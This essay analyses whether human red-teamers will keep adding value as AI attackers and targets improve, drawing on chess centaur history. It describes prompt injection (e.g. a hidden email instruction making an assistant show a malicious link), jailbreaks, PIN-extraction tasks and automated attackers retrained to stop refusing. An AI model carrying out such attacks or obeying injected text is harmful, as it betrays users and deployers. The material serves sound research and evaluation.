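# What happens to human red-teamers once AI models outclass them

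## Red-teaming, and what being outclassed would mean

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose, with its owner's consent, to find its failures before others do. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red" team played the enemy, and computer security adopted the practice long before language models existed. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming should be treated as an outgrowth of red-teaming in computer security. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the field has no consensus on the scope of AI red-teaming, how to structure it or how to assess it.

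Companies still do a good deal of red-teaming. Microsoft founded its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 products (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). OpenAI has invited outside testers to attack its major models since 2022. At first people mostly wrote the attacks by hand. In automated red-teaming, an AI model or a search program writes and refines them, and researchers now publish far more about this than about manual red-teaming. Of the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, 190 were automated. These figures come from publications, and companies may divide the work differently. The attacking programs and the models under test are both improving, which raises the question of when a human tester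 stops adding anything.

### From a goal to a judged result

Suppose a company offers a chat service run by a language model, a program that answers text with text, and instructs the model never to reveal a certain PIN. The red-teamer, or attacker, tries to get the model, or target, to reveal it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of task among those used to train an AI attacker.

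Before typing anything, the red-teamer needs a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Here the attacker wants a four-digit PIN, knows it exists but has not seen the company's instructions, and can change only the messages in the chat. A tester who may read those instructions has an easier task, so the company would learn less from a success about what a stranger could do.

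The red-teamer then writes a message, reads the reply, guesses why it failed and tries again. At the end a judge, which may be a person or a model, decides whether the attack succeeded and how harmful the result is. For a PIN, a few lines of code can judge most replies, but they would miss one that spelled the digits out as words or gave them backwards. The tester then writes up what worked. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes campaigns in which testers usually record the prompt and the response, the category of the finding, a risk level and the reasons for it. OpenAI then decides whether the behaviour breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one.

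An attack on the PIN rule is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions it should not obey. The injection is direct if the attacker types it into the chat, and indirect if the attacker hides it in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. If the company's model also summarised incoming mail, an outsider could hide an instruction in an email and wait for an employee to ask for a summary. The employee, as the user, would have done nothing wrong and might not notice anything. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a worse version, in which a scammer's email makes the assistant show its user a malicious link. The attack works because models often have trouble distinguishing their owner's instructions from the data they are processing.

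A jailbreak is an input that gets past the developer's own ban on a kind of content, so that the model gives help it was trained to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. Getting a model to reveal a four-digit PIN is different, because the digits are harmless in themselves and the model should withhold them only because the company's instructions say so. Developers may train models to obey such instructions too. Wallace and colleagues, for example, rewarded the models under attack for keeping a PIN secret. The terms are used loosely, however, and Bullwinkel and colleagues classify one of their own jailbreaks under the technique "LLM Prompt Injection".

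The security company Gray Swan used the same elements in a large public competition, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In the competition, 464 participants attacked 13 models. Each scenario, or test case, specified an innocent task for the model, where the attack could go, a harmful action to trigger and what counted as success. The attacker controlled only part of one email, file or web page, but could read the whole preceding conversation and knew the exact action to aim for. Real attackers rarely know so much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates they report as an upper bound for one-shot attacks of this kind. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the model had carried out the harmful action, and a language model scored the final reply on criteria that included whether it hid the attack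 from the user.

### What a success rate counts

The usual measure of an attacker, or of a target's weakness, is the attack success rate. It can mean the share of attempts that work or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works. Take two attackers who each get ten attempts at each of five scenarios:

| | Successes in the five scenarios | Rate per attempt | Rate per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
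| Attacker A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 of 50 = 10% | 5 of 5 = 100% |
| Attacker B | 10, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 15 of 50 = 30% | 2 of 5 = 40% |

Attacker A succeeds in 10% of attempts but 100% of scenarios. Attacker B succeeds three times as often per attempt but in far fewer scenarios. The scenario rate is more useful to an owner who wants to know which attacks can work at all, while the attempt rate matters more to one who expects a steady stream of similar attacks.

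The gap is just as wide in real data. In the competition, Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of attempts, but participants broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 8.5% of attempts and in all 37 scenarios. It was therefore seventeen times as vulnerable as Claude Opus 4.5 when measured by attempts, but not quite three times as vulnerable when measured by scenarios. The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated from attempts or submissions, because participants could try an attack, look at the response and ask for a verdict only if it seemed promising. The organisers logged 8,648 successes, which was 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts and 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

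Success rates per scenario also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1% and *K* at 392, that chance is 98%. These numbers come from *Comparison requires valid measurement* by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), which re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods. One method scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 responses in which to succeed at each request and the second had one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2, with no jailbreak. With fifty responses to each request, at a setting that makes the output more random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the study that supplied the requests, the rate with one response each was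 31%, though that study used a different judge.

The formula assumes that every attempt is equally likely to work, which is seldom true. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 documentation of Claude Opus 4.6, for a setting where the model operates a graphical interface without safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate would reach 98% after only twenty. Attacks probably succeed almost at once in some cases and almost never in others. This matters for any contest between people and machines, because a program can easily make thousands of attempts and a person cannot. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which announced the AI attacker that Wallace and colleagues trained, compares the attacker with people by scenario, then reports a later result as an average over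 attempts.

The judge adds an error of its own. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate is on average

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly passes) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two equally safe targets. Attacks succeed against each one half the time, and a judge labels about 80% of each target's outputs correctly. The measured success rates can still come out at 60% and 46% if the judge makes different mistakes on each target. In their example, the judge catches 90% of successful attacks on the first target and wrongly counts 30% of failed ones as successes. On the second target, those rates are 76% and 16%.

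### Four jobs

Success rates measure only the attack, but red-teaming also involves work before and after it. The whole exercise can be divided into four jobs: choosing objectives, writing attacks, noticing new failure classes and judging harm.

Somebody has to decide that the PIN is worth protecting. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the damage a system could do in the world and working back to the attacks that might cause it. The same model is much riskier when it summarises patient records than when it helps with fiction. The choice of objective also affects how likely an attack is to succeed. Feffer and colleagues gave the same AI attacker different instructions across 22,500 attacks. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the target model.

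Writing attacks means sending a message, reading the reply and revising. Noticing a new failure class is harder to pin down. A failure class is a kind of failure with a common cause. A tenth rewording that extracts the PIN is just another example of a known class. If a tester discovered that the model gives up any secret when asked to translate its own instructions, that would be a new class, since it would apply to passwords and customer names as well, and one repair might fix it. Ahmad and colleagues report a real case in which testers talking to GPT-4o found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. A tester working down a list of forbidden topics would have had no obvious place to record that. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking in the same way, because a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, can only measure harms that somebody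 has already defined.

The PIN example is one of the easiest cases for judging harm. It takes a specialist to judge whether a laboratory protocol would really help someone make a weapon, and Microsoft's team called in specialists when neither its own members nor a language model could assess an output.

AI can take over one of the four jobs while people keep another, and attacking need not be the last job it takes over. Researchers at OpenAI have used a model to generate goals for an automated attacker, and report that more capable AI also helps judge whether attacks succeed. They add that automated attackers have tended to repeat known tactics or produce new ones that don't work.

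### Beating the machine and adding to it

Arguments about human red-teamers tend to conflate three questions: whether a person attacks better than an AI, whether a person working with an AI attacks better than the AI alone, and whether a person is needed for work other than attacking.

The answers can differ. Suppose an AI attacker breaks 60 of 100 scenarios and a person breaks 20. If the AI also broke all 20 of the person's scenarios, pooling their results adds nothing. If it missed five of them, the pair breaks 65, so the person contributes despite doing much worse alone. The pair might also do worse than the AI alone, breaking only 55, if the person keeps overruling the AI's better ideas.

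Human added value is what people and AI achieve together minus what the AI achieves alone. In these cases it is zero, five and minus five. Chess has a long record of the same comparison from centaurs, which are teams of a person and a chess program playing as one side. A fair test has to give the lone AI the time and money that the person would have used. Otherwise part of the apparent human contribution may come from extra attempts, and the formula for repeated attempts shows how much those alone can improve the result.

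The result also depends on what one counts. If one counts only broken scenarios, a tester who breaks none but points out a class of failure that no scenario covers adds nothing, even though that may be the most useful find of the exercise. Wallace and colleagues similarly caution that their attacker's higher success rate does not make it better than people in general, since people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it missed. Even if people add nothing to the attacking, they may still be needed to choose objectives or judge harm, but this should be tested in the same way, by comparing the objectives or verdicts produced with and without them.

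"Outclassed" is ambiguous in a similar way. A target outclasses red-teamers if they can't make it fail with any realistic effort, and an AI attacker outclasses them if it finds the same failures sooner and others as well. One can happen without the other. Participants in the Gray Swan competition broke all 13 models, so no target had outclassed them as a group, yet GPT-Red later did far better than people on a replica of the scenarios. A target might also defeat both people and AI attackers, and its owner would then have trouble telling whether the model was safe or nobody knew how to test it. Ahmad and colleagues recognized in 2024 that a target could outclass testers in two of the jobs separately. More robust models would take more effort to jailbreak, and judging the outputs of more knowledgeable models would take more knowledge, so a tester might still be able to break a model without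 knowing how bad the result was.

There are three views of what comes next. The first is that human attackers will fail more often as the capability gap (the difference in general ability between attacker and target) widens, until they add nothing to what AI attackers find. The second is that people will keep finding kinds of failure that AI attackers miss, however good AI becomes at finding the known kinds. The third is that people will leave the attacking to AI and move to setting its objectives.

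## What people added to chess engines from 1998 to today

Chess-playing programs, or engines, became about as strong as the best human players around the turn of the century. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but he still tied two matches in 2003 against programs of the kind people ran at home. For those few years a person and an engine were roughly equal partners. Kasparov (2010) recalls the hope that together they would produce "the highest level of chess ever played".

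Kasparov tried the idea in June 1998 in León, Spain, in a six-game match against Veselin Topalov, another leading grandmaster. Each had a computer at the board, and the software included several engines and databases of past games (History of Information, *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*). The players won two games each and drew two, and Kasparov won a five-minute play-off (Hartston 1998, *Chess*). Hartston called the match "rather pointless". It was pointless as a test of what people added to engines, because both sides had a very strong person and similar software, and no engine played alone.

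### Two amateurs and a theory

The freestyle tournaments that began in 2005 came closer to testing what people added to engines. Entrants could use any number of people, engines and computers, or let an engine play by itself. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi and the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* ran eight of these events, known as PAL/CSS, up to 2008.

Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire, won the first freestyle chess tournament. They used three ordinary computers and four engines, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). In the final they won 2.5 to 1.5 against a grandmaster who had a strong colleague and his own computers. Some onlookers suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping them, which he denied.

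The ratings explain the suspicion. Chess uses the Elo scale, on which, as Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, describe it, regular club players fall between 1200 and 1800 and grandmasters mostly above 2500. If one side's rating is *d* points lower than the other's, its expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)).

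A side rated 200 points below its opponent can expect to score 24% of the possible points. That falls to 9% at a gap of 400 rating points and 1% at 800. Cramton was rated 1685 and Stephen 1398, while the grandmaster's colleague was rated above 2600. Without computers, Cramton could have expected to score about half a point in a hundred games against that colleague.

*AI in Chess* (2026) quotes the general lesson Kasparov drew from the result. He wrote that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong player with a machine and an inferior process.

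A four-game final won by one point is weak evidence for so broad a claim. The amateurs had also come through a qualifier and finished ahead of the powerful Hydra chess machines, so luck probably doesn't fully explain their win. But nobody entered the same three computers and four engines with a simple program to choose among their moves, so we can't tell how much of the win came from the two people's process rather than their equipment. The second half of the claim has held up better. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, observes that chess masters who knew little about computers had done rather poorly in the early freestyle events. Chess skill was therefore not the main thing people were adding.

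### What centaurs did

Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who directed the largest freestyle event of 2014, lists the ways a person could improve on an engine. Most involve how to use the engine rather than which move to choose. An engine searches possible continuations and gives each position a value, measured in pawns. Searching deeper makes the value more accurate, but every extra step takes longer. A person could decide which positions deserved the time, have the engine search far down one critical line, or ask for several candidate moves instead of one. When the engine rated two moves as equal, the person could choose the one that suited a longer-term plan.

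Centaurs did much of their work before the game. They studied opponents and prepared openings (the first dozen or more moves) to reach positions where their own side would be easier to play. They also ran several engines at once and compared them.

A game from the ninth round in 2014 shows why comparing engines helped. Black had a winning queen check, but several engines evaluated it at or near zero, meaning a draw. The win required giving up a rook for a return that came about ten moves later. In tests after the game, Houdini 4, one of the three most popular engines, took 80 minutes to show even a tiny advantage for Black. Stockfish took three minutes, and Rybka 4, which had gone out of fashion, took five. Black trusted his engines and went into an equal endgame. His opponent was running a different engine, Komodo, and saw the winning move on the screen while Black was still thinking. Someone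 who noticed that two engines gave different evaluations would have known where to look further, without having to play better than either engine.

Knowing where engines go wrong could also win games. Edwards (2023) gives an example from his own play in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. A book on the opening recommended a move that won a pawn, and the engines of the time rated it highly. But it led to an endgame in which the defender could block every way forward, so the extra pawn was worthless. Edwards chose another move, aiming for a different endgame he had worked out was winning. The engines could not search far enough ahead to tell the two endgames apart.

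### Rating the moves

*Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) rates players on their moves and ignores who won, because tournament results are a noisy measure of strength. A professional may play only 50 games in a year, but those games contain some 1,500 real decisions.

The method starts with a strong engine that assigns a value to every reasonable move in a position. The error in a player's move is the difference between its value and that of the best move. Regan estimates from many such errors how small a difference the player can detect and how reliably the player avoids bad moves. He uses those two estimates to project the average error the player would make on a fixed set of positions from world championship games, so a player gets no credit for having had easy positions. He then converts that average into an Elo rating, using players whose ratings are already known. After an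 adjustment for lopsided positions, the average error is about 0.057 of a pawn per move for a 2700 player and about 0.088 for a 2200 player.

Regan and colleagues applied this to freestyle chess by comparing the 129 games of three PAL/CSS finals from 2007 and 2008 with 84 games from the same period between seven of the strongest engines playing alone. They also included 90 games from a 2013 engine tournament.

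| | Rating, all moves | Rating, first 60 moves of each game |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

In the first column, the centaurs lead the engines of their day by 121 rating points, which would mean winning about two-thirds of the points in a match. But the engines' games ran much longer, and their late moves lowered their rating. With a cut-off at move 60, the lead shrinks to 56 rating points, or about 58% of the match points.

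Even the smaller figure may overstate what people added. The engines in that comparison series ran on ordinary personal computers, usually with one processor core each, whereas a freestyle team could spread its analysis over several machines. The scale is also least certain for ratings this high, since Regan calibrated it on players rated between 2200 and 2700. Finally, Rybka 3 was used to evaluate the moves, and many of the teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, so their moves may have matched its choices because the engines were related, not because the moves were good.

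Regan had already tried to deal with the last problem in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), using Stockfish 4 to evaluate moves. He compared 850 freestyle performances with about as many by engines alone from the same years. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often the moves matched Stockfish's first choice, but slightly fewer than half when they were ranked by average error. Regan and colleagues also found that centaurs steered games towards forcing positions, where one move is clearly best and any player matches Stockfish more often. So the freestyle teams' lead on matching may partly reflect a human taste for forcing play, and the evidence that they made better moves is weaker than it first looks.

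The centaurs' style of play was closer to that of people than to that of engines, even though the engines did most of the calculating. This is good evidence that people were influencing the games.

Regan and colleagues conclude from the 2013 row that the centaurs' advantage "does not survive to today". But the row compares 2013 engines with centaurs from 2007 and 2008, whose engines were five years older. It establishes that an engine playing alone had caught up with the best past teams, but not whether a person could still improve on a 2013 engine. There had been no large freestyle tournament since 2008 to test that.

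### The events of 2014 and 2017

In the Freestyle Battle of 2014, thirty entrants each played all the others for $20,000 in prizes. In every round they could choose to play as centaurs or let an engine play automatically. People took the top two places. *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014) lists Anson Williams's team, Intagrand, first with 20.5 points from 29 games and Maximus second with 19.5. Intagrand had four members, including a specialist in opening preparation, while Maximus was one man, Alvin Alcala (Ang, *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, 2014).

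The final standings are a poor measure of what humans added, because more than four-fifths of the field were centaurs. Nickel's count of the games between centaurs and unattended engines is more useful. After 18 rounds the centaurs had won 24 of these games, drawn 59 and lost 13. They therefore scored 55.7% of the points, equivalent to a lead of about 40 Elo points. Over 96 games with so many draws, luck alone typically shifts the score by about three percentage points, so the result doesn't quite rule out that the two groups were equally strong. The centaurs also played White, which moves first, in more than half of the games. Averaging their scores with White and Black lowers the figure to 54.4%.

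The centaurs played 30 of the 96 games against a private engine called Cryptic, which two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran on machines with 16 or 20 cores. They won four of those games, lost four and drew 22. Against all the other engines they scored 58%. In 2014, then, a centaur could expect to beat a typical unattended engine by a modest margin but had no advantage over the best-equipped one. Hardware may again explain part of the 58% score, since most centaurs had two computers running.

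People had chosen the unattended engine's hardware and prepared its opening book, a store of moves for it to play before it starts calculating. The comparison therefore measures only what a person added during the game.

By 2017 even that modest margin had gone. In that year's Ultimate Challenge, on the same server, the engine entry Zor was leading late in the event, and the organisers expected a favourable tie-break to keep it there. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a participant who played as Ozymandias calculated everyone's performance ratings. After about 20 rounds Zor stood at 2600 and another engine entry, Soloman, at 2594. Three centaurs came next among the regular players, at 2589, 2588 and 2587. The eleven-point rating gap between Zor and the highest of these centaurs is worth about one and a half points in a hundred games, far less than such a tournament can detect.

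Some people on the same list played both as centaurs and by leaving the engine alone, so their ratings in the two modes can be compared. Of the seven who played at least six games each way, three had higher ratings as centaurs and four had higher ratings with the engine alone. The average difference was about four points in the engine's favour. The samples are tiny, and people chose when to switch. Ozymandias had also corrected some results for mouse slips and lost connections, which would tend to help the centaurs, because those errors are part of the effect of having a person play.

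In the discussion *$20,000 ICUC* after the event, Ozymandias put two centaurs at the top but called the gap between them and the best engines "negligible". Ozymandias still maintained that a centaur plays better than an engine, but conceded that the choice had become "more a question of style than one of strength". Another participant, Jef Kaan, disagreed, saying he could use his own opening analysis, look at several engines and pick an aggressive move when he sensed an attack. Ozymandias looked at Kaan's two wins and found that the opponents' prepared opening moves had been poor in both.

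In the same thread, Thomas Zipproth, who maintained an opening library called Cerebellum, described how programs had taken over work on openings that only people used to do. From about the end of 2015, he wrote, he could solve every problematic position he met by calculating more lines and adding lost games to the library. The exceptions, which were too rare to matter much, were very closed positions, some endgames and fortresses, where the weaker side sets up a defence that the stronger side can't break. Cramton and Stephen's better process had included work like this, and a program can usually carry out a process once someone can write it down.

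### What a veto costs

Regan notes in *The New Chess World Champion* that by the time Komodo won the seventh TCEC engine championship, the top engine was rated almost 450 points above any person. A player rated 450 points below an opponent can expect to score 7% of the points against them. Letting a person overrule a much stronger engine usually loses points, even if the person steps in only when a move looks wrong.

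Suppose an engine makes a mistake on 100 of 1,000 moves. Its human partner spots 80% of the mistakes and always finds a better move, but he also overrules 5% of the good moves. He therefore overrules 80 bad moves and 45 good ones. If a wrong veto does about as much harm as a right one does good, the team plays better than the engine alone.

Now give him an engine that makes only 10 mistakes in 1,000 moves. He is as good a judge as before, but he will overrule 8 bad moves and about 50 good ones. To break even, each right veto would have to save more than six times what a wrong one costs. In general, if a share *q* of the vetoes are right, a right one gains *g* and a wrong one loses *c*, overruling pays only when

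q × g > (1 − q) × c.

As the engine improves, *q* falls even if the person gets no worse. It probably falls faster than in the example, because the mistakes a strong engine still makes are likely to be the ones people find hardest to see.

A person can still help a stronger engine by overruling it only when they have a specific reason to think it is wrong. Even a low-rated player can have such a reason, because ratings average over all positions, and a weak player who recognises a fortress that the engine has misjudged is right about that position. A partner who overruled the engine only in fortresses might do so once in twenty games and still improve the results. The disagreement between engines in the 2014 game was a similar sign that an engine might be wrong. The person needs a way to tell when the engine is wrong, and better engines leave fewer errors to find.

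A human partner can hurt an engine's results even without overruling its moves. Nickel points out that centaurs lost time operating their machines, while an engine playing alone could use all of its opponent's thinking time and reply at once. People also made clerical errors. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* reviews the 2014 games and finds several in which someone entered the wrong move. In another, a player short of time resigned a position that was only slightly worse, apparently because he thought he had blundered.

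### Correspondence chess

If people still had something to add, it should show in correspondence chess. Players have days for each move, so the lost seconds don't matter, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. Its world championship finals go back to 1950. The figures below come from CCLA, an American correspondence league, for finals up to the 32nd, and from the ICCF's own reports for later ones.

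| Final | Years | Drawn games | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 22 of 85 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 52 of 120 | 43% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 43 of 120 | 36% |
| 20th | 2004–11 | 71 of 105 | 68% |
| 25th | 2009–13 | 90 of 120 | 75% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 127 of 136 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 119 of 136 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 126 of 136 | 93% |

Draws were already common before engines mattered, but the draw rate rose steeply afterwards. The small dip in the 32nd final is misleading because one player lost 13 of his 16 games. *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio* records that a US Chess forum member ran some of those games through Stockfish and found the final positions even. The player presumably stopped for reasons unrelated to his positions. Among the other 16 players, at most four of the 120 games had a winner. Edwards took the title with two wins, and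 he says one of them came from a clerical error.

The 33rd final ended with 126 draws and ten wins, all ten because a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, died suddenly (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The ten players who received those points shared the title. The 34th final began in December 2024, and by August 2026 players had finished 54% of its games, "unfortunately all in draws" (Tani, 2026, the next report). The federation has had trouble finding enough qualified players who want to take part.

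No unattended engine played in these finals, so they can't directly measure what the humans added. One centaur could beat another through better judgement, better hardware or more hours of computing. Draws are ambiguous too. If chess is a draw with good play, as most of these players believe, a human can't improve the score of an engine that already plays well enough not to lose, however much he understands. Regan makes the related point that if an engine rated 3300 can draw one game in five against any opponent, no opponent can have a rating above about 3700.

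Edwards writes that until a few years before he won his title, he could still win by out-researching opponents. He gives the example of a 2017 game in which he had prepared a strong new move before play began. He thinks this changed with engines that use neural networks to evaluate positions. In his view, the remaining chance of winning lies in slow manoeuvring in positions where the pawns are locked and the advantage builds up over dozens of moves. He tried this in the world final, where he needed 37 moves to induce his opponent to advance one pawn. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have let his opponent claim a draw. He tried something else, and the game was drawn.

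### Dating the end

When people stopped adding value to chess engines depends on how much time the players have. In games lasting a few hours, centaurs (teams of humans and engines) probably had a real advantage from 2005 to 2008, though part of it came from hardware. In 2014 they still scored slightly better than typical unattended engines, but no better than the strongest. In 2017 there was no measurable difference, so people stopped adding value in freestyle chess between 2014 and 2017. In correspondence chess they seem to have added value for longer, perhaps until about 2020. The 33rd final, which started in November 2022, is the first in which no game was won on the board.

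Others have dated the end of the centaur era both earlier and later. Gwern, quoted in avturchin's *Gwern about centaurs* (2018), held that the era "lasted barely a decade" and that the person then became a net liability. The 2014 results count against so early an end, at least for teams facing ordinary engines. They also don't show that the average centaur was a liability later on, only that he made no visible difference. Wilkenfeld, in *Can Chess Survive Artificial Intelligence?*, still claimed in 2019 that human–computer teams are better than any computer playing alone. The essay gives no results to support this, and the latest large tournament by then had suggested otherwise.

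With so many draws, a small human contribution might not show in the results. The federation has begun testing ways to separate players again. One trial, which readers discuss in the comments under ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* (2025), splits the points of a drawn game 3–1 if one side finishes with more material. In another event, the organisers impose the openings. Harvey Williamson, who is playing in it, says in *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025) that he expects 99% of the games to have a winner. Openings that favour one side would give a skilled person room to do better than an engine again, but the organisers would have to enter an engine playing without human help to find out whether anyone does.

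## The view that human attackers fail as the capability gap grows

Chess engines kept improving while human players stayed about as strong as before, and the further the players fell behind, the less they could contribute. According to the first view, the same will happen to human red-teamers. Another reason for this view comes from how people attack language models.

Most handwritten jailbreaks rely on persuasion or trickery. For example, the attacker may give a respectable reason for a request or approach it through steps that each look harmless. This works only if the target misses something the attacker knows, such as the real reason for the request or where the steps lead. It is easier to fool someone who knows less than you do, so a ten-year-old can fool a younger brother with a story their mother wouldn't believe.

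A more capable target is better at working out the purpose of a request and keeping track of how a long conversation began. Its training data also probably include accounts of tricks that worked on earlier models. People can respond with more elaborate deceptions, but only ones they can devise and keep consistent. AI attackers have no such fixed limit, because developers can build them from the same models they are testing. If this argument is right, people will succeed less often against each new generation of targets, while AI attackers from the same generation as their targets will do about as well as before.

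The argument assumes that seeing through tricks is part of general ability, so a model that gets better at exams and programming also becomes harder to fool. It also assumes that the target model acts on what it recognises. A model could recognise a dangerous request and still answer it if its developer had never trained it to refuse.

### Setting models against each other

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested the argument by having language models attack other language models. They studied more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 different targets. They measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in fourteen subjects, and they call attacking a more capable target a weak-to-strong problem.

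The attackers used four methods that imitate human red-teamers, including PAIR and Crescendo. Many models would refuse to help with a jailbreak, so the researchers first retrained the open ones to stop refusing. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a public collection for comparing jailbreaks. An attacker got 25 attempts at each request and only the best one counted, so the success rates here are shares of requests, not attempts.

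Panfilov and colleagues report that more capable models were better attackers, and that attacks succeeded much less often once the target's ability exceeded the attacker's. They also report that an attacker's success was more closely related to its scores in the social-science subjects of MMLU-Pro than to its scores in the technical ones.

The third finding is what one would expect if these attacks work by persuasion, and it led the researchers to urge developers to measure how persuasive and manipulative their models are. But the evidence is fairly weak, because models that do well in psychology usually do well in chemistry too, which makes the two sets of scores hard to separate. Testing persuasion itself would be more direct. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes experiments in which one language model tries to persuade another, and such results could replace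 exam scores as the measure of an attacker's ability.

### From exam scores to success rates

Panfilov and colleagues then fitted a formula to the results. It uses the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

The capability gap is the difference between the two models' scores on this scale:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

The gap is positive when the attacker is more able and negative when the target is. The success rate follows a straight line once it is on the same scale:

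logit(success rate) = *w* × gap + *b*.

The slope *w* measures how strongly the success rate depends on the gap, and the intercept *b* sets the success rate against an equally capable target, where the gap is zero. With the paper's slope of 1.73, each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6.

With logits, the same improvement in exam score counts for more near the top of the scale. The odds of a successful attack fall by a factor of 1.4 when the target's score rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and by a factor of 3.6 when it rises from 0.90 to 0.95. This makes some sense, because the second improvement halves the target's errors, while the first removes only a tenth of them.

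To forecast human performance, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human attacker scores 0.898 on MMLU-Pro. Against a target that scores 0.95, the gap in logits is 2.18 − 2.94, or about −0.77. Multiplying by 1.73 and adding the intercept of −0.79 gives −2.12, the logit of 11%. The first column of results below shows the same calculation for other targets.

| Target's score | Gap for a human at 0.898 | Success rate with *b* = −0.79 | Success rate with *b* = +0.79 |
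|---|---|---|---|
| 0.898 | 0 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% | 37% |
| 0.99 | −2.42 | 0.7% | 3% |

The last column is included because the minus sign in −0.79 is doubtful. The paper's appendix prints the equation in the form above, which gives the lower set of numbers. But it also lists the line fitted to each target separately, and most of those intercepts are positive. For OpenAI's o3 the intercept is +0.73, which would mean that an attacker of equal capability succeeds on about two-thirds of requests.

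If the intercept has the opposite sign, people's success rate is still forecast to fall, but considerably later. A target would have to score about 0.996, instead of 0.99, before the rate fell to 0.7%. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025) offers a little outside evidence on targets as capable as their attackers. It found that a strong model could jailbreak a copy of itself, and that this weakness had grown quickly over the preceding year. That finding is consistent with either intercept, but it supports the idea that matching the attacker's capability is not enough to protect a target.

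### What people would still add

The formula is more useful for comparing people with AI attackers than for judging whether targets will be safe. An AI attacker that keeps pace with its targets always has a capability gap of zero. With the printed intercept, the formula predicts that this attacker will succeed on 31% of requests whether the target scores 0.90 or 0.99, while the human success rate falls from 31% to under 1% between those two scores.

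How much a person adds then depends on how far their successes overlap with the AI's. If the two succeed independently against a target that scores 0.95, the person's 11% adds about 7 percentage points to the AI's 31%, because the AI fails on 69% of the requests the person breaks. Against a target that scores 0.99, the person adds half a point by the same calculation. Panfilov and colleagues did not measure this overlap. The view that people find what machines miss implies that it is small.

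The formula also implies that a deployed model becomes easier to break over time, because its score stays fixed while people can download better and better attackers. Against a target at 0.80, an attacker at 0.62 succeeds on 9% of requests, one at 0.80 on 31%, and one at 0.90 on 65%. Panfilov and colleagues point out this risk from open models. The formula also means that a person using a good enough model can be a much stronger attacker than that person alone.

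### A person with an exam score of 0.898

No people took part in the experiment. The researchers represented the human attacker as a number in a formula fitted to language models, and every part of that step is open to question.

The score looks generous. It equals an estimate published with MMLU, the older and easier test on which MMLU-Pro builds, for experts each working in their own field. No red-teamer is an expert in all fourteen subjects. Yet a lower score makes the forecast less believable, because the predicted success rate becomes too low. A tester who scores 0.62 should succeed on only 0.6% of requests against a target that scores 0.95. In the 2025 challenge that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, participants broke every model many times. This doesn't refute the formula, because the attacks and the number of attempts were different, but it seems very unlikely that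 the participants succeeded because they could score at expert level in subjects like law and chemistry.

A knowledge test is an odd measure of attacking skill. It works fairly well for language models because their abilities tend to rise together, so a model with a better exam score also writes better, plans better and follows the attack instructions more closely. People's abilities are much less closely linked. A good red-teamer may know little physics but have spent years learning what makes models fail. Among people, exam scores may predict almost nothing about attack success, in which case there is no sensible value to put into the formula for a human attacker.

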